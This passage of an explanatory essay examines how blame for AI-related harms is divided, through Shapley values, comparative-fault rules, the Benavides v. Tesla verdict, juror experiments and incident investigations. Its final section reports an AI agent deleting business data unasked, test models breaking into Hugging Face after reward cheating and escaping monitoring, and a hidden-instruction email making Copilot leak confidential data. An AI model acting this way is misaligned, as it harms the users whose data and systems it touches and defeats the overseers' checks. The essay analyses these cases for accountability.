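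The rule can also divide a loss that comes in stages. Suppose restoring the wholesaler's records from separate backups would have taken a day and cost the wholesaler $90,000. The developer and deployer would then have caused $90,000 of the loss even if the hosting firm had been careful, and the other $810,000 needed all three. The Shapley value splits the $90,000 equally between the developer and deployer and the $810,000 equally among all three, so the developer and deployer would each owe $315,000 and the hosting firm $270,000. In this version, what would have happened does affect the shares. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* favors the Shapley value over the NESS test partly because the Shapley value takes account of how much value was lost.

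Ferey and Dehez describe two cases in which the parties contribute unequal amounts. In the first, three firms release 50, 30 and 30 units of poison into a salmon pond, and anything above 75 kills the fish. In the second, a bridge collapses under 16 units, a train weighs 10, and three people have carelessly left loads of 6, 3 and 3 on the bridge. The two rules give these results:

| Case | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
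|---|---|---|
| Deleted records (all three conditions needed) | 1 each | 1/3 each |
| Seven polluters (any five enough) | 1/3 each | 1/7 each |
| Two fires (either enough) | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Salmon pond (50, 30 and 30 units) | 1, 1/2 and 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 |
| Bridge (6, 3 and 3 units) | 1/2 each | 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 |

The rules give different results because they measure different things. The degree of responsibility depends on how close each cause came to being decisive, and several causes can all be decisive at once. The Shapley value divides a fixed total, so one party's share can rise only if another's falls. If there had been only five polluters, each would have had a degree of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/5. Adding two more firms reduces each firm's degree to 1/3, because the damage no longer depends on any one firm, but reduces its Shapley value only to 1/7, because the same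 total is now divided among seven firms.

An investigator also cannot tell from Shapley values alone whether removing a particular cause would have prevented the harm. Two fires have a share of half each if either would have burned the house, and also if the house could burn only when they merged. Someone would have to put out both fires to save the house in the first case, but only one in the second. The pond and the bridge form a similar pair. The largest polluter was necessary but not sufficient, and the heaviest load was sufficient but not necessary, yet both have a share of 2/3.

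The size of a contribution may not affect its share. In the example of the frozen bank account, any three of the four false reports were enough and no two were, so each supplier has a Shapley value of 25%. Shares in proportion to their points (45, 40, 35 and 30) would be 30%, 27%, 23% and 20%, which the supplier of the 30-point report would probably prefer. A defender of the Shapley value would say that the points don't matter, because the 30-point report did exactly as much to freeze the account as the 45-point one.

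### Where the equal split comes from

The main argument for the Shapley value is that no other rule meets certain requirements of fairness. In one standard list, there are four:

1. The shares add up to the whole loss.
2. Two parties that would make the same difference to every group pay the same.
3. A party that never makes a difference pays nothing.
4. When there are two separate losses, each party's share of the total is the sum of its shares of the two.

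*Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023) uses results of this kind to argue that companies that fixed prices together should divide the compensation they owe by the Shapley value. Its further requirement that the division not depend on the units of measurement, such as tons or liters, is hard to dispute.

For the deleted records, the first two requirements settle the answer. The three conditions make the same difference to every group, so the companies must pay equal shares of the $900,000, which are $300,000 each. The one-third share is therefore not a finding about the deletion. Someone who thinks the deployer was far more careless than the hosting firm will reject the second requirement for dividing the payment, and no further evidence about causes could prove them wrong.

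The shares also depend on what counts as a party. Suppose the deployer gave the agent write access and turned off an alarm that would have stopped the command, and the harm required both mistakes. If each condition counts separately, there are four with a share of 1/4 each, and the deployer owes $450,000 for its two. If each company counts once, however many mistakes it made, the deployer owes $300,000. Ferey and Dehez count wrongdoers and assume that no loss occurs when everyone behaves properly. The employee's harmless request is therefore not counted, but only because the law has already decided whose conduct was wrongful.

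Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, argue that fault can be included by using a weighted Shapley value, which matches the two steps in the American Law Institute's Restatement, where damages are divided first by causation and then by responsibility. If the weights for the developer, deployer and hosting firm were 30, 50 and 20, the companies would owe $270,000, $450,000 and $180,000. For an indivisible injury that needed every condition, each company's share is its weight multiplied by the loss. The causation step doesn't affect the division, which depends entirely on who chooses the weights and how.

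### Whether causation has degrees

Some philosophers think that shares of causation should limit what a victim can recover. Alex Kaiserman defends this position, called partial liability, under which a wrongdoer should owe compensation only to the degree that the wrong contributed to the loss. With equal shares, the wholesaler could then recover at most $300,000 from each company. If a hardware failure that nobody was to blame for had also been necessary, and counted equally, each company would owe $225,000 and the wholesaler would bear the remaining $225,000.

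Wright, who developed the NESS test, denies that causation comes in degrees. A condition either passes the test or fails it, and in his view what people call a larger causal share is a larger share of fault or some other kind of responsibility.

The deleted records favor Wright's view. The write access was in no sense more necessary than the reachable backups. The salmon pond is harder for him, because it seems natural to say that the firm with 50 units did more to kill the fish than a firm with 30, even if all three were equally careless. But it is not clear what "more" means. The firm released more poison, and it was also the only one whose absence would have saved the fish. These two facts need not go together. At the bridge, for example, the heaviest load was not necessary for the collapse. The legal scholar Strassfeld, in *Causal Comparisons*, likewise finds multiple meanings in the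 statement that one cause was more important than another, so a court would have to choose a meaning before comparing causes.

Shares can still be useful. Companies could agree in advance to divide losses by the Shapley value, just as partners can agree to split a bill equally. In *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems*, Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi propose putting their own formula into contracts between manufacturers and suppliers. Such a formula depends more on the parties' consent than on a theory of degrees of causation.

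### The smoker exposed to asbestos

The case for calculating shares from data is strongest when the risks are known. Luo and colleagues ask how much responsibility to assign to each exposure when a worker who smoked and was exposed to asbestos develops lung cancer. The risks given earlier are 12 cases per 10,000 people with neither exposure, 95 with smoking alone, 67 with asbestos alone and 451 with both.

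One approach is to calculate, for each exposure, the probability that it was necessary for the worker's cancer. Without smoking, there would have been 67 cases instead of 451, so smoking was necessary in 384 of them, or 85%. Without asbestos, there would have been 95 cases, so asbestos was necessary in 356, or 79%. The two probabilities add up to 164% because many of the cancers required both exposures. The $2.7 million from the deleted records raised the same problem.

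Luo and colleagues therefore sort the 451 cases by what would have happened to each person under other exposures, and assign shares to each type:

| What the cancer required | Smoking's share | Asbestos's share |
|---|---|---|
| Both exposures | 50% | 50% |
| Smoking, with or without asbestos | 100% | 0% |
| Asbestos, with or without smoking | 0% | 100% |
| Either exposure | 50% | 50% |
| Neither exposure | 0% | 0% |

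Nobody can tell which type a given patient was, and the four risks don't even fix the number of each type. Between 301 and 356 of the patients needed both exposures, and up to 55 would have become ill with either one. But the shares can still be calculated in three steps:

1. The 12 people who would have become ill anyway go to the background, which leaves 439 cases.
2. The 95 cases with smoking alone and the 67 with asbestos alone both include the people who would have become ill anyway and the people for whom either exposure was enough. The difference of 28 must therefore be the number who needed only smoking minus the number who needed only asbestos.
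3. All the other cases split equally, so smoking gets half of 439 + 28, or 233.5 cases, and asbestos gets half of 439 − 28, or 205.5.

Dividing by 451 gives 51.77% for smoking, 45.57% for asbestos and 2.66% for the background. In general, if R₀, R_S, R_A and R_SA are the risks with neither exposure, smoking alone, asbestos alone and both, smoking's share is

(R_SA + R_S − R_A − R₀) / (2 × R_SA)

This is also the Shapley value of the risks. If smoking comes first, it adds 83 cases to the original 12. If it comes second, it adds 384 cases to the 67 from asbestos. The average is 233.5, as before. The two methods agree because the shares in the table are each patient's own Shapley values, and averaging those over all patients gives the Shapley value of the average risk.

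The calculation assumes that nothing else explains the differences between the groups and that neither exposure ever protects anyone. Both assumptions could fail for AI systems. Deployers that give agents too much access may also be careless in other ways, and extra access might occasionally prevent a loss by letting an agent repair a fault. The calculation also assumes the figures in the table, including the equal splits.

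The method also covers only two causes, so it cannot yet handle the three conditions behind the deleted records. And it gives the exposures no share when a person would have become ill anyway, even if smoking brought the cancer on ten years early. Greenland and Robins's objection to the doubling rule applies here too.

### What the data settle

Without a rule of fairness, the four risks can divide the 451 cases only into four parts. The background accounts for 12 cases, smoking alone adds 83 and asbestos alone adds 55. The other 301 cases, two thirds of the total, are an excess that appears only when both exposures are present. Giving the whole excess to smoking would make its share 85%, and giving it all to asbestos would leave smoking with 18%. Both divisions fit the data as well as an equal split does. The two probabilities of necessity add up to so much because each includes the whole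 excess.

Luo and colleagues apply other rules to the same risks. One reserves more responsibility for the patient's own vulnerability and gives 33% to smoking, 30% to asbestos and 37% to the background. Another treats negligent exposure at work as more blameworthy than smoking. It gives asbestos between 56% and 57%, making it the main cause instead of smoking. They leave the choice between such rules to experts in the field, such as lawyers.

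The choice of rule matters less when one cause does most of the harm alone. In a hypothetical variation, Luo and colleagues raise the risk from asbestos alone from 0.67% to 4.00% and leave the other three risks unchanged. Asbestos then has the larger share under all four of their rules, including one that deliberately favors blaming smoking. A court could reasonably use such data to decide which cause was more important, even if not to set an exact percentage.

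At the other extreme, two conditions can each be harmless without the other, such as a careless model and unnecessary write access at a company where nothing else could destroy the data. Three of the four risks are then zero, and the formula gives each condition 50% whether the risk with both present is one in ten or one in a million. Better data on losses would improve the estimate of that risk but would not change the shares, because the equal split is a convention of fairness.

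## How juries and statutes divide fault

Courts rarely need a formula for causal shares because juries mostly divide fault. In a typical American case, jurors first decide whether each party was careless and whether its carelessness was a legal cause of the harm. They then give each party at fault a percentage, and the percentages add up to 100. The deployer's write access and the hosting firm's badly placed backups were equally necessary for the deletion of the records, but a jury could give the deployer twice the hosting firm's percentage if, for example, the deployer had ignored its own security policy.

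The payments depend on the jury's percentages and on each state's statutes and earlier court decisions, so the same percentages can produce very different payments in different states.

### What each rule pays

Suppose the wholesaler was careless too, because it ignored two emails advising it to keep its own copy of its order records. A jury assigns 10% of the fault to the wholesaler, 30% to the developer, 40% to the deployer and 20% to the hosting firm. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) sort the American rules into those about the victim's own fault and those about several defendants.

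There are four main rules about the victim's fault:

- **Pure comparative negligence:** the court deducts the victim's percentage from the damages.
- **Contributory negligence:** a victim with any fault at all gets nothing.
- **The 50% bar:** the court deducts the victim's percentage, but a victim with half of the fault or more gets nothing.
- **The 51% bar:** the court deducts the victim's percentage, but a victim with more than half of the fault gets nothing.

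The wholesaler's $900,000 loss would then lead to these payments:

| Wholesaler's share of fault | Pure comparative negligence | 50% bar | 51% bar | Contributory negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $900,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| 10% | $810,000 | $810,000 | $810,000 | $0 |
| 49% | $459,000 | $459,000 | $459,000 | $0 |
| 50% | $450,000 | $0 | $450,000 | $0 |
| 51% | $441,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

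The rules for multiple defendants matter most when one of them can't pay. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own percentage. Under joint and several liability, the victim can demand full damages from any defendant at fault, and that defendant can then usually try to recover the excess from the others. Some states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant whose fault reaches a cut-off, often 51%. Others start with several liability but reallocate any uncollectible share.

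If the wholesaler's share is 10% and the deployer is bankrupt, the results are:

| Rule | Most the developer owes | Most the hosting firm owes | Most the wholesaler can collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $270,000 | $180,000 | $450,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $810,000 | $810,000 | $810,000 |
| Joint and several liability from 51% | $270,000 | $180,000 | $450,000 |
| Several liability with reallocation | $450,000 | $300,000 | $750,000 |

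Reallocation here divides the deployer's $360,000 among the other three parties, including the wholesaler, in proportion to their fault. American courts and statutes usually reallocate shares this way. In a 1983 California case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the court refused to split a missing party's share equally and instead scaled up the remaining shares of 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. Nguyen and colleagues found equal splitting only in a Texas statute that divides legal liability by the number of defendants. The Shapley value's equal shares for the deleted records therefore have little support in American practice.

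### Legal cut-offs and the genetic threshold

With the 50% and 51% bars, as with the threshold in the genetic model, a small change has no great effect unless it crosses the line, in which case it changes the outcome completely. A legislature chose the legal line and can move it, but the model's threshold for schizophrenia has to be 2.33 to match the roughly 1% of people who develop the illness.

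The legal threshold is also sharper than the genetic one. Researchers can replace the genetic threshold with a smooth curve and still predict the same number of affected relatives. A smooth curve could not replace a 50% bar, because a wholesaler with 49% of the fault receives $459,000 and one with 50% receives nothing.

A deeper difference is that another risk factor always moves a person toward the threshold, because latent liability is a total, while another careless party moves everyone else away from the cut-off by reducing their shares of the fault. Suppose the wholesaler and the deployer are each 50% at fault. The wholesaler gets nothing under the 50% bar. If the jury then finds that the hosting firm was just as careless, each share falls to a third and the wholesaler is owed $600,000, although its own conduct has not changed.

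### Benavides v. Tesla

The clearest example of a jury dividing fault between a person and an automated system is *Benavides v. Tesla*. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He was using Autopilot, which steers the car within its lane and controls its speed but requires an attentive driver. The system limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it.

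According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but gave no audible warning of them and never applied its emergency brakes. It ran the stop sign and hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was severely injured.

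McGee settled with the plaintiffs, so Tesla was the only defendant at the trial. The jury still divided fault between them, and in August 2025 it found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports that the jury awarded $59 million for the parents' loss of their daughter and $70 million for Angulo's injuries, a total of $129 million. Under several liability, Tesla owed only its 33% share, about $42.6 million. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks that down into $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Under joint and several liability, the plaintiffs could have demanded up to $129 million from Tesla, less any credit for McGee's settlement.

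The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Tesla owed all of that, whatever McGee's percentage of fault. The percentages may still matter, because Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court, if it doesn't overturn the verdict, to base the cap on Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation. That would limit punitive damages to about $128 million. A cap based on the full $129 million would be $387 million, well above the $200 million award.

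In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. According to Insurance Journal, she found that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

#### The dispute over causation

In a motion after the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the "sole but-for and proximate cause" of the crash. McGee had admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been watching the road. That admission shows that his inattention was a but-for cause, but not that it was the only one.

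Tesla's better argument is that a different design would not have prevented the crash. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, and by Tesla's account, tests of the top-rated cars of 2019 showed that none could have avoided the collision. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, likewise says that the plaintiffs identified no car of that year that would have avoided it. If no reasonable design would have prevented the crash, Tesla's design was not a but-for cause, and Tesla's share of the fault should have been zero.

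The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, monitored drivers better and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. Tesla stated in its manual that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed McGee to use it on a county road. He had also accumulated 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in three months. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. The plaintiffs' experts thought he had become complacent and confused about what the system could do. McGee testified he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

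The weak point is what McGee would have done without Autopilot. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, conceded that he might have been distracted by his phone anyway and that any firm opinion on this would be speculative. The evidence about the strikeouts is more persuasive, because the system had repeatedly identified McGee as inattentive. Other cars of 2019 lacked the proposed features, which is relevant to whether Tesla's design was defective but doesn't settle causation. The but-for test compares the crash with what would have happened in a properly designed car, even if nobody was selling one.

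#### What the 67% and 33% measure

If the jury was right that both McGee and Tesla were but-for causes, the 67% to 33% split can't measure how necessary each one was. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which also supports Tesla on appeal, points out that the plaintiffs tried the case only on strict liability, which requires proof that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless. The jurors therefore had to compare a driver's recklessness with a defect in a car, rather than two degrees of carelessness. This is similar to Lewontin's comparison of mortar with bricks, except that a jury has to give an answer.

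Tesla also asked for a new trial, arguing that McGee's share should be "much closer to 100% than 67%". No measurement could show whether 67%, 80% or 95% is correct. A judge can order a new trial if the percentages go against the clear weight of the evidence, but that standard allows a wide range of percentages.

The same percentages would have had a very different effect if McGee had been the injured plaintiff. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, and that a driver with McGee's share of the fault would collect nothing in most states. A driver with a $10 million loss and 67% of the fault would recover nothing under either the 50% or the 51% bar, but would recover $3.3 million under pure comparative negligence.

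### Where jurors move the AI's share

In *Benavides*, the jury divided fault between a person and a company. It could not assign a percentage to Autopilot, because software is not a legal person and can't owe damages. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to the blame people would have assigned to an AI system if the law had allowed it.

They recruited 199 Americans online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and taught them to look for carelessness, but-for causation and foreseeability. Each participant judged two of four invented cases. One resembles the deleted records. An AI system deletes important business data without asking, and the victim, who managed the shared server, had ignored two emails recommending backups. Participants divided the fault three times:

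1. They divided it among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system.
2. They divided it again without the AI system, after learning that it was not a legal person.
3. They divided it once more after learning how the law would turn their percentages into payments, with a calculator that showed the amounts.

About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. They did so in 37% of the answers about the deleted data but only 10% of those about a harmful weight-loss plan, a case where the researchers gave the deployer no causal role.

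The second step took this share away, and participants had to move it elsewhere. Three people who judged a case about a leaked manuscript had all started with 10% for the victim, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI system. The table gives their new percentages and what they would mean for a victim with a $900,000 loss under pure comparative negligence:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | Victim is owed |
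|---|---|---|---|---|
| First participant | 10% | 55% | 35% | $810,000 |
| Second participant | 12% | 47% | 41% | $792,000 |
| Third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% | $675,000 |

The first participant gave the AI system's whole share to the deployer. The second increased all three percentages in proportion. The third reduced the deployer's percentage and more than doubled the victim's, though the victim's conduct had not changed.

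Nguyen and colleagues call a shift of fault to the victim or user "blame leakage". It occurred in 71 of 97 answers (73%) if the baseline is the deployer taking the AI system's entire share, and in 26 of 95 (27%) if the baseline is a proportional increase for everyone. The lower figure is better evidence that participants changed their minds, because a proportional increase leaves the parties' relative fault unchanged. Even the 27% may include ordinary second thoughts, since no comparison group repeated the task with the AI system still on the list. The researchers reduced this problem by reminding participants of their earlier answers.

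The law could prevent the shift by treating an AI system like an employee. An employer usually takes on an employee's entire share of the fault. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added these to get 64%, above the state's 60% cut-off for joint and several liability. Under the same approach, a jury would first state an AI agent's share, and the court would then add it to the deployer's.

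### How precise the percentages are

Participants in this experiment were better at ranking the parties than at giving similar parties similar percentages. Before dividing the fault, they answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party caused the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. When these answers implied more blame for one party than another, that party received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. When the answers for two parties were identical, their percentages were within ten points of each other in only 37% of comparisons. Randomly reassigning the percentages would have produced 58% and 27%.

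The yes-or-no questions are crude, so two parties with the same answers may still have differed in ways that mattered to participants. But a court should probably put more trust in a jury's finding that the deployer was more at fault than the hosting firm than in the exact shares of 40% and 20%.

In the case about the deleted data, the victim's average share was 41% after the AI system was removed from the list. The same share would reduce the wholesaler's $900,000 to about $530,000. But individual answers varied widely. In one group, 17 of 51 answers gave the victim a share between 50% and 70%, high enough that the victim would recover nothing under the 50% bar.

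### Whether jurors aim for a cut-off

Jurors who know about a cut-off might adjust their percentages to get the payment they want. In the third step, a third of the participants learned only rules without cut-offs, and the rest learned one rule with a cut-off. In the groups with a cut-off, 10 of 258 answers (3.9%) crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) in the group that had not heard of the cut-offs. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect alone, but together they raised the share of answers on the victim's side of the cut-off by 3.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 7.6 points.

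Some of the few changes look deliberate. One participant raised a deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, and justified this by assuming the deployer had promised to keep the data safe, a promise the case description did not mention. Another lowered a victim's share from 50% to 49% but gave almost the same explanation as before. No participant whose answer crossed a threshold mentioned the legal rule as a reason.

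Real juries may be more willing to adjust fault percentages to avoid a cut-off. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Eli Best and John Donohue, which found that juries in states with a 51% bar were less likely to put a victim above 50% than juries in states with pure comparative negligence. Other differences between the states could explain this. The experiment avoids that problem by assigning the rules at random, but its participants read short descriptions alone and had no injured person in front of them. Many also started far from a cut-off. For contributory negligence, only 23% of initial answers were in the range the researchers considered close enough to test the rule's effect.

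### Ratings of cause and ratings of blame

Jurors might also confuse how much a party caused with how much it was at fault, which courts try to separate. In their first study, Carro and Lagnado asked 50 participants about both, using the story in which a user asks an AI system to make money and it decides to hack bank accounts. On average, participants rated the AI system 80 out of 100 for causing the losses and the user 42. For blame, the averages were 78 and 45.

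A second study varied how much the AI system decided for itself:

| What the AI system decided | Cause: AI system | Cause: user | Blame: AI system | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the user ordered the hacking) | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The method | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The goal and the method | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

When the AI system only followed orders, participants rated it much higher as a cause than as blameworthy. They evidently could distinguish causation from blame, at least when someone else had clearly made the decision. When the AI system already chose the method, letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference.

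These ratings are not shares of 100%, and the two causal ratings add up to about 130 when the AI system chose the method. A court that wanted to use them as shares would have to scale them down to total 100%, and the result would depend on which parties it had asked about. Adding the developer to the story reduced the user's causal ratings but not the AI system's, although the developer was further from the hacking than either.

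Participants also judged a human to be more of a cause than an AI system that did the same thing in the same role. This could work against a human operator in court. Jurors wouldn't necessarily blame AI systems less overall, though, because the ratings in the table show the opposite when the AI system made the important decision.

In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, most participants gave the AI system no fault. The participants' training in the legal tests may partly explain this, but the cases also differed in that none involved an AI system that set out to rob a bank.

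### Statutes for AI

Some legislatures have begun to write rules for dividing fault over AI harms. In May 2026, Colorado passed a law to replace its earlier AI Act, effective January 1, 2027. Nguyen and colleagues report that it covers claims under the state's antidiscrimination law about important decisions that automated technology materially influenced. In these cases, developers and deployers are each to be held responsible according to their relative fault. For example, if a biased scoring tool led a landlord to reject a tenant, a jury could assign 70% of the fault to the tool's developer and 30% to the landlord who relied on it. The rule would not apply to the deleted records, which involved no discrimination.

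Nguyen and colleagues want joint and several liability for companies and people who carelessly deploy or use generative AI, because blame often shifts to users, who usually have less money than deployers. Nevada and Oregon normally limit each careless defendant to its own share of the loss, but they already make similar exceptions for some kinds of pollution. The proposal would not help when the blame shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers, because the court deducts the victim's share first. It would also expose a small deployer with 1% of the fault to nearly the whole loss.

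The European Union's product liability directive is closer to this proposal than to Colorado's rule. Under Article 12, companies liable for the same damage can be jointly and severally liable. Suppose the developer of an agent and the maker of a faulty backup program are both liable for the loss of a private customer's photographs, worth €9,000. The customer can demand the whole €9,000 from either company.

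Under Article 13, a third party's contribution does not reduce what a company owes the victim. But if the victim was also at fault, a court may reduce or refuse compensation. If these rules had applied to the crash in Key Largo, McGee's 67% share of the fault would not have reduced what Tesla owed Angulo and Benavides Leon's family, but it could have reduced or defeated a claim by McGee himself.

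## How investigators establish the conditions of an AI failure

An investigator usually lists the conditions that led to a failure, rather than assigning percentages as a jury does, and gives evidence that changing each condition would have prevented the failure or made it less likely. Investigators of plane crashes and industrial accidents have worked this way for decades, and researchers are now adapting their methods to AI.

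### Accident theory

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents no matter how careful their operators are, because their parts interact in ways nobody planned and one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds and depended on a token in an unrelated file, so it fits this description well.

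In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason, who developed the Swiss cheese model, distinguished the mistake made just before an accident from the weaknesses that designers and managers had left in the system much earlier. Firing the person who made the last mistake does not fix those weaknesses.

The engineer Nancy Leveson pointed out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that an accident can happen even if every part works as designed. At PocketOS, the token worked, and wiping the volume deleted its backups, as Railway's documentation said it would. Leveson wants investigators to ask which limits on the system were missing and who could have imposed them.

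These theories have more in common with Rothman's sufficient causes than with the liability-threshold model, because they don't give any condition a weight.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

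The National Transportation Safety Board published its report in November 2019. It gave as the probable cause that Vasquez failed to monitor the road and the driving system because she was looking at her phone. It also listed contributing factors:

- Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks.
- Uber supervised its vehicle operators ineffectively.
- Uber did too little about operators' tendency to stop paying attention when automation usually works.
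- Herzberg, who was impaired by drugs, crossed outside a crosswalk.
- Arizona's transportation department did not oversee the testing of automated vehicles sufficiently.

The board traced Uber's three failings to an inadequate safety culture.

Only one person faced criminal charges. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber as a company. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

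The board agreed with the prosecutors about Vasquez and put her inattention first among the factors, but it addressed its recommendations to Uber, the federal road safety regulator, the state of Arizona and an association of state vehicle agencies. These organizations could change how companies test automated cars, while a conviction could at most make other operators more attentive. If the list had ended with Vasquez, the next operator would have had the same job and been just as tempted to stop paying attention, which is a reason to list the other factors even though some people worry that a long list dilutes blame.

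Even the board's list was selective. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with the braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Disabling the braking was therefore very likely a but-for cause of her death. The board discussed this decision at length, but its statement of probable cause covers it only indirectly, under Uber's assessment of risks.

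### Conditions behind an agent's failure

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt this kind of investigation to AI agents. They took inspiration from a system that aviation investigators use to trace accidents from a pilot's error back to supervision and company policy. Their framework has three categories:

- **System factors** come from how the developer built the agent, such as its training data, its standing instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools.
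- **Contextual factors** come from the particular job, such as a vague request, a malicious web page or a tool with more access than the job needs.
- **Cognitive errors** are flaws in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted. The term describes the agent's behavior and doesn't imply a human-like mind.

System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which come closest to the harm. The framework also specifies the records an investigator needs to check each kind of factor. For the deleted records, it might look like this:

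| Kind of factor | Possible finding | Records that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training never taught the model to ask before deleting | Training documents and logs of changes to the model |
| Contextual | The agent could write to live data, and the backups were within reach | Permissions, tool documentation and the state of the storage before and after |
| Cognitive | The agent treated a request to remove duplicates as a reason to delete everything | The model's written reasoning, its commands and their timestamps |

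The developer, the deployer and the hosting firm would each hold some of these records, so no single company could complete the table alone.

When records are missing, investigators may be unable to choose between explanations that call for different fixes. In 2025 researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a legitimate request, or had recognized them as malicious and complied anyway. A filter that marks outside text as untrusted might solve the first problem but not the second. The model's written reasoning could help show which one occurred, although such reasoning doesn't always match how a model reached its answer.

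The records may also be deleted. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic, as of 2025, kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers of OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements under which the companies kept none of this data. If the wholesaler had noticed its loss only after two months, much of the evidence in the table might have been gone.

Even a developer with complete records can struggle to establish what caused a failure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company wrote that changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, which "had looked beneficial individually", might have caused the problem in combination. Their effects may have added up until the flattery became obvious, or the problem may have needed all three. OpenAI could in principle find out by training eight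 versions, one for each combination of the changes. This would be expensive, but geneticists can't run a similar experiment on a patient.

The framework generates hypotheses but has no step for deciding whether a factor was necessary.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives several contributing conditions:

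- Earlier training had reinforced some attempts to cheat on tasks.
- Some of the test tasks may have had no solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898.
- The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible.
- Agents that were supposed to work separately communicated and adopted one another's goals.
- The tests ran without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products.
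- OpenAI's system for monitoring the models' reasoning did not cover these tests.
- Staff noticed early signs of trouble in May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant they were.

OpenAI supports some of these items with evidence about what would have happened under different conditions. In a later test, adding the software and instructions from ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

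The claim about monitoring is weaker than it looks because it concerns the monitoring OpenAI was using by late August, which may have been better than what it had in July. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the signs in May had not led anyone to stop the tests. The hundredfold reduction is stronger evidence that the missing safeguards mattered, but it is a change in a rate, so it doesn't prove that the safeguards would have prevented this break-in.

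The list of conditions depends partly on how the investigator describes the event. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company initially saw the break-in mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models using unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks. A security investigation might have examined the test environment but not the models' training. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes the list as "a failure of safeguards", which is reasonable but leaves out the tasks and the ignored warnings.

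OpenAI also investigated itself, with no independent body like the transport board to write the findings. But two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, separately investigated the models' behavior and published their own report the same day.

### Looking for one agent and one step

Agents produce long logs, and an investigator may have thousands of failures to explain, so researchers have tried to automate the work. The best-known test of these automated methods is Who&When, a collection of 184 failures by teams of AI agents. For each failure, a person has marked the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error. A program reads the log and must identify both.

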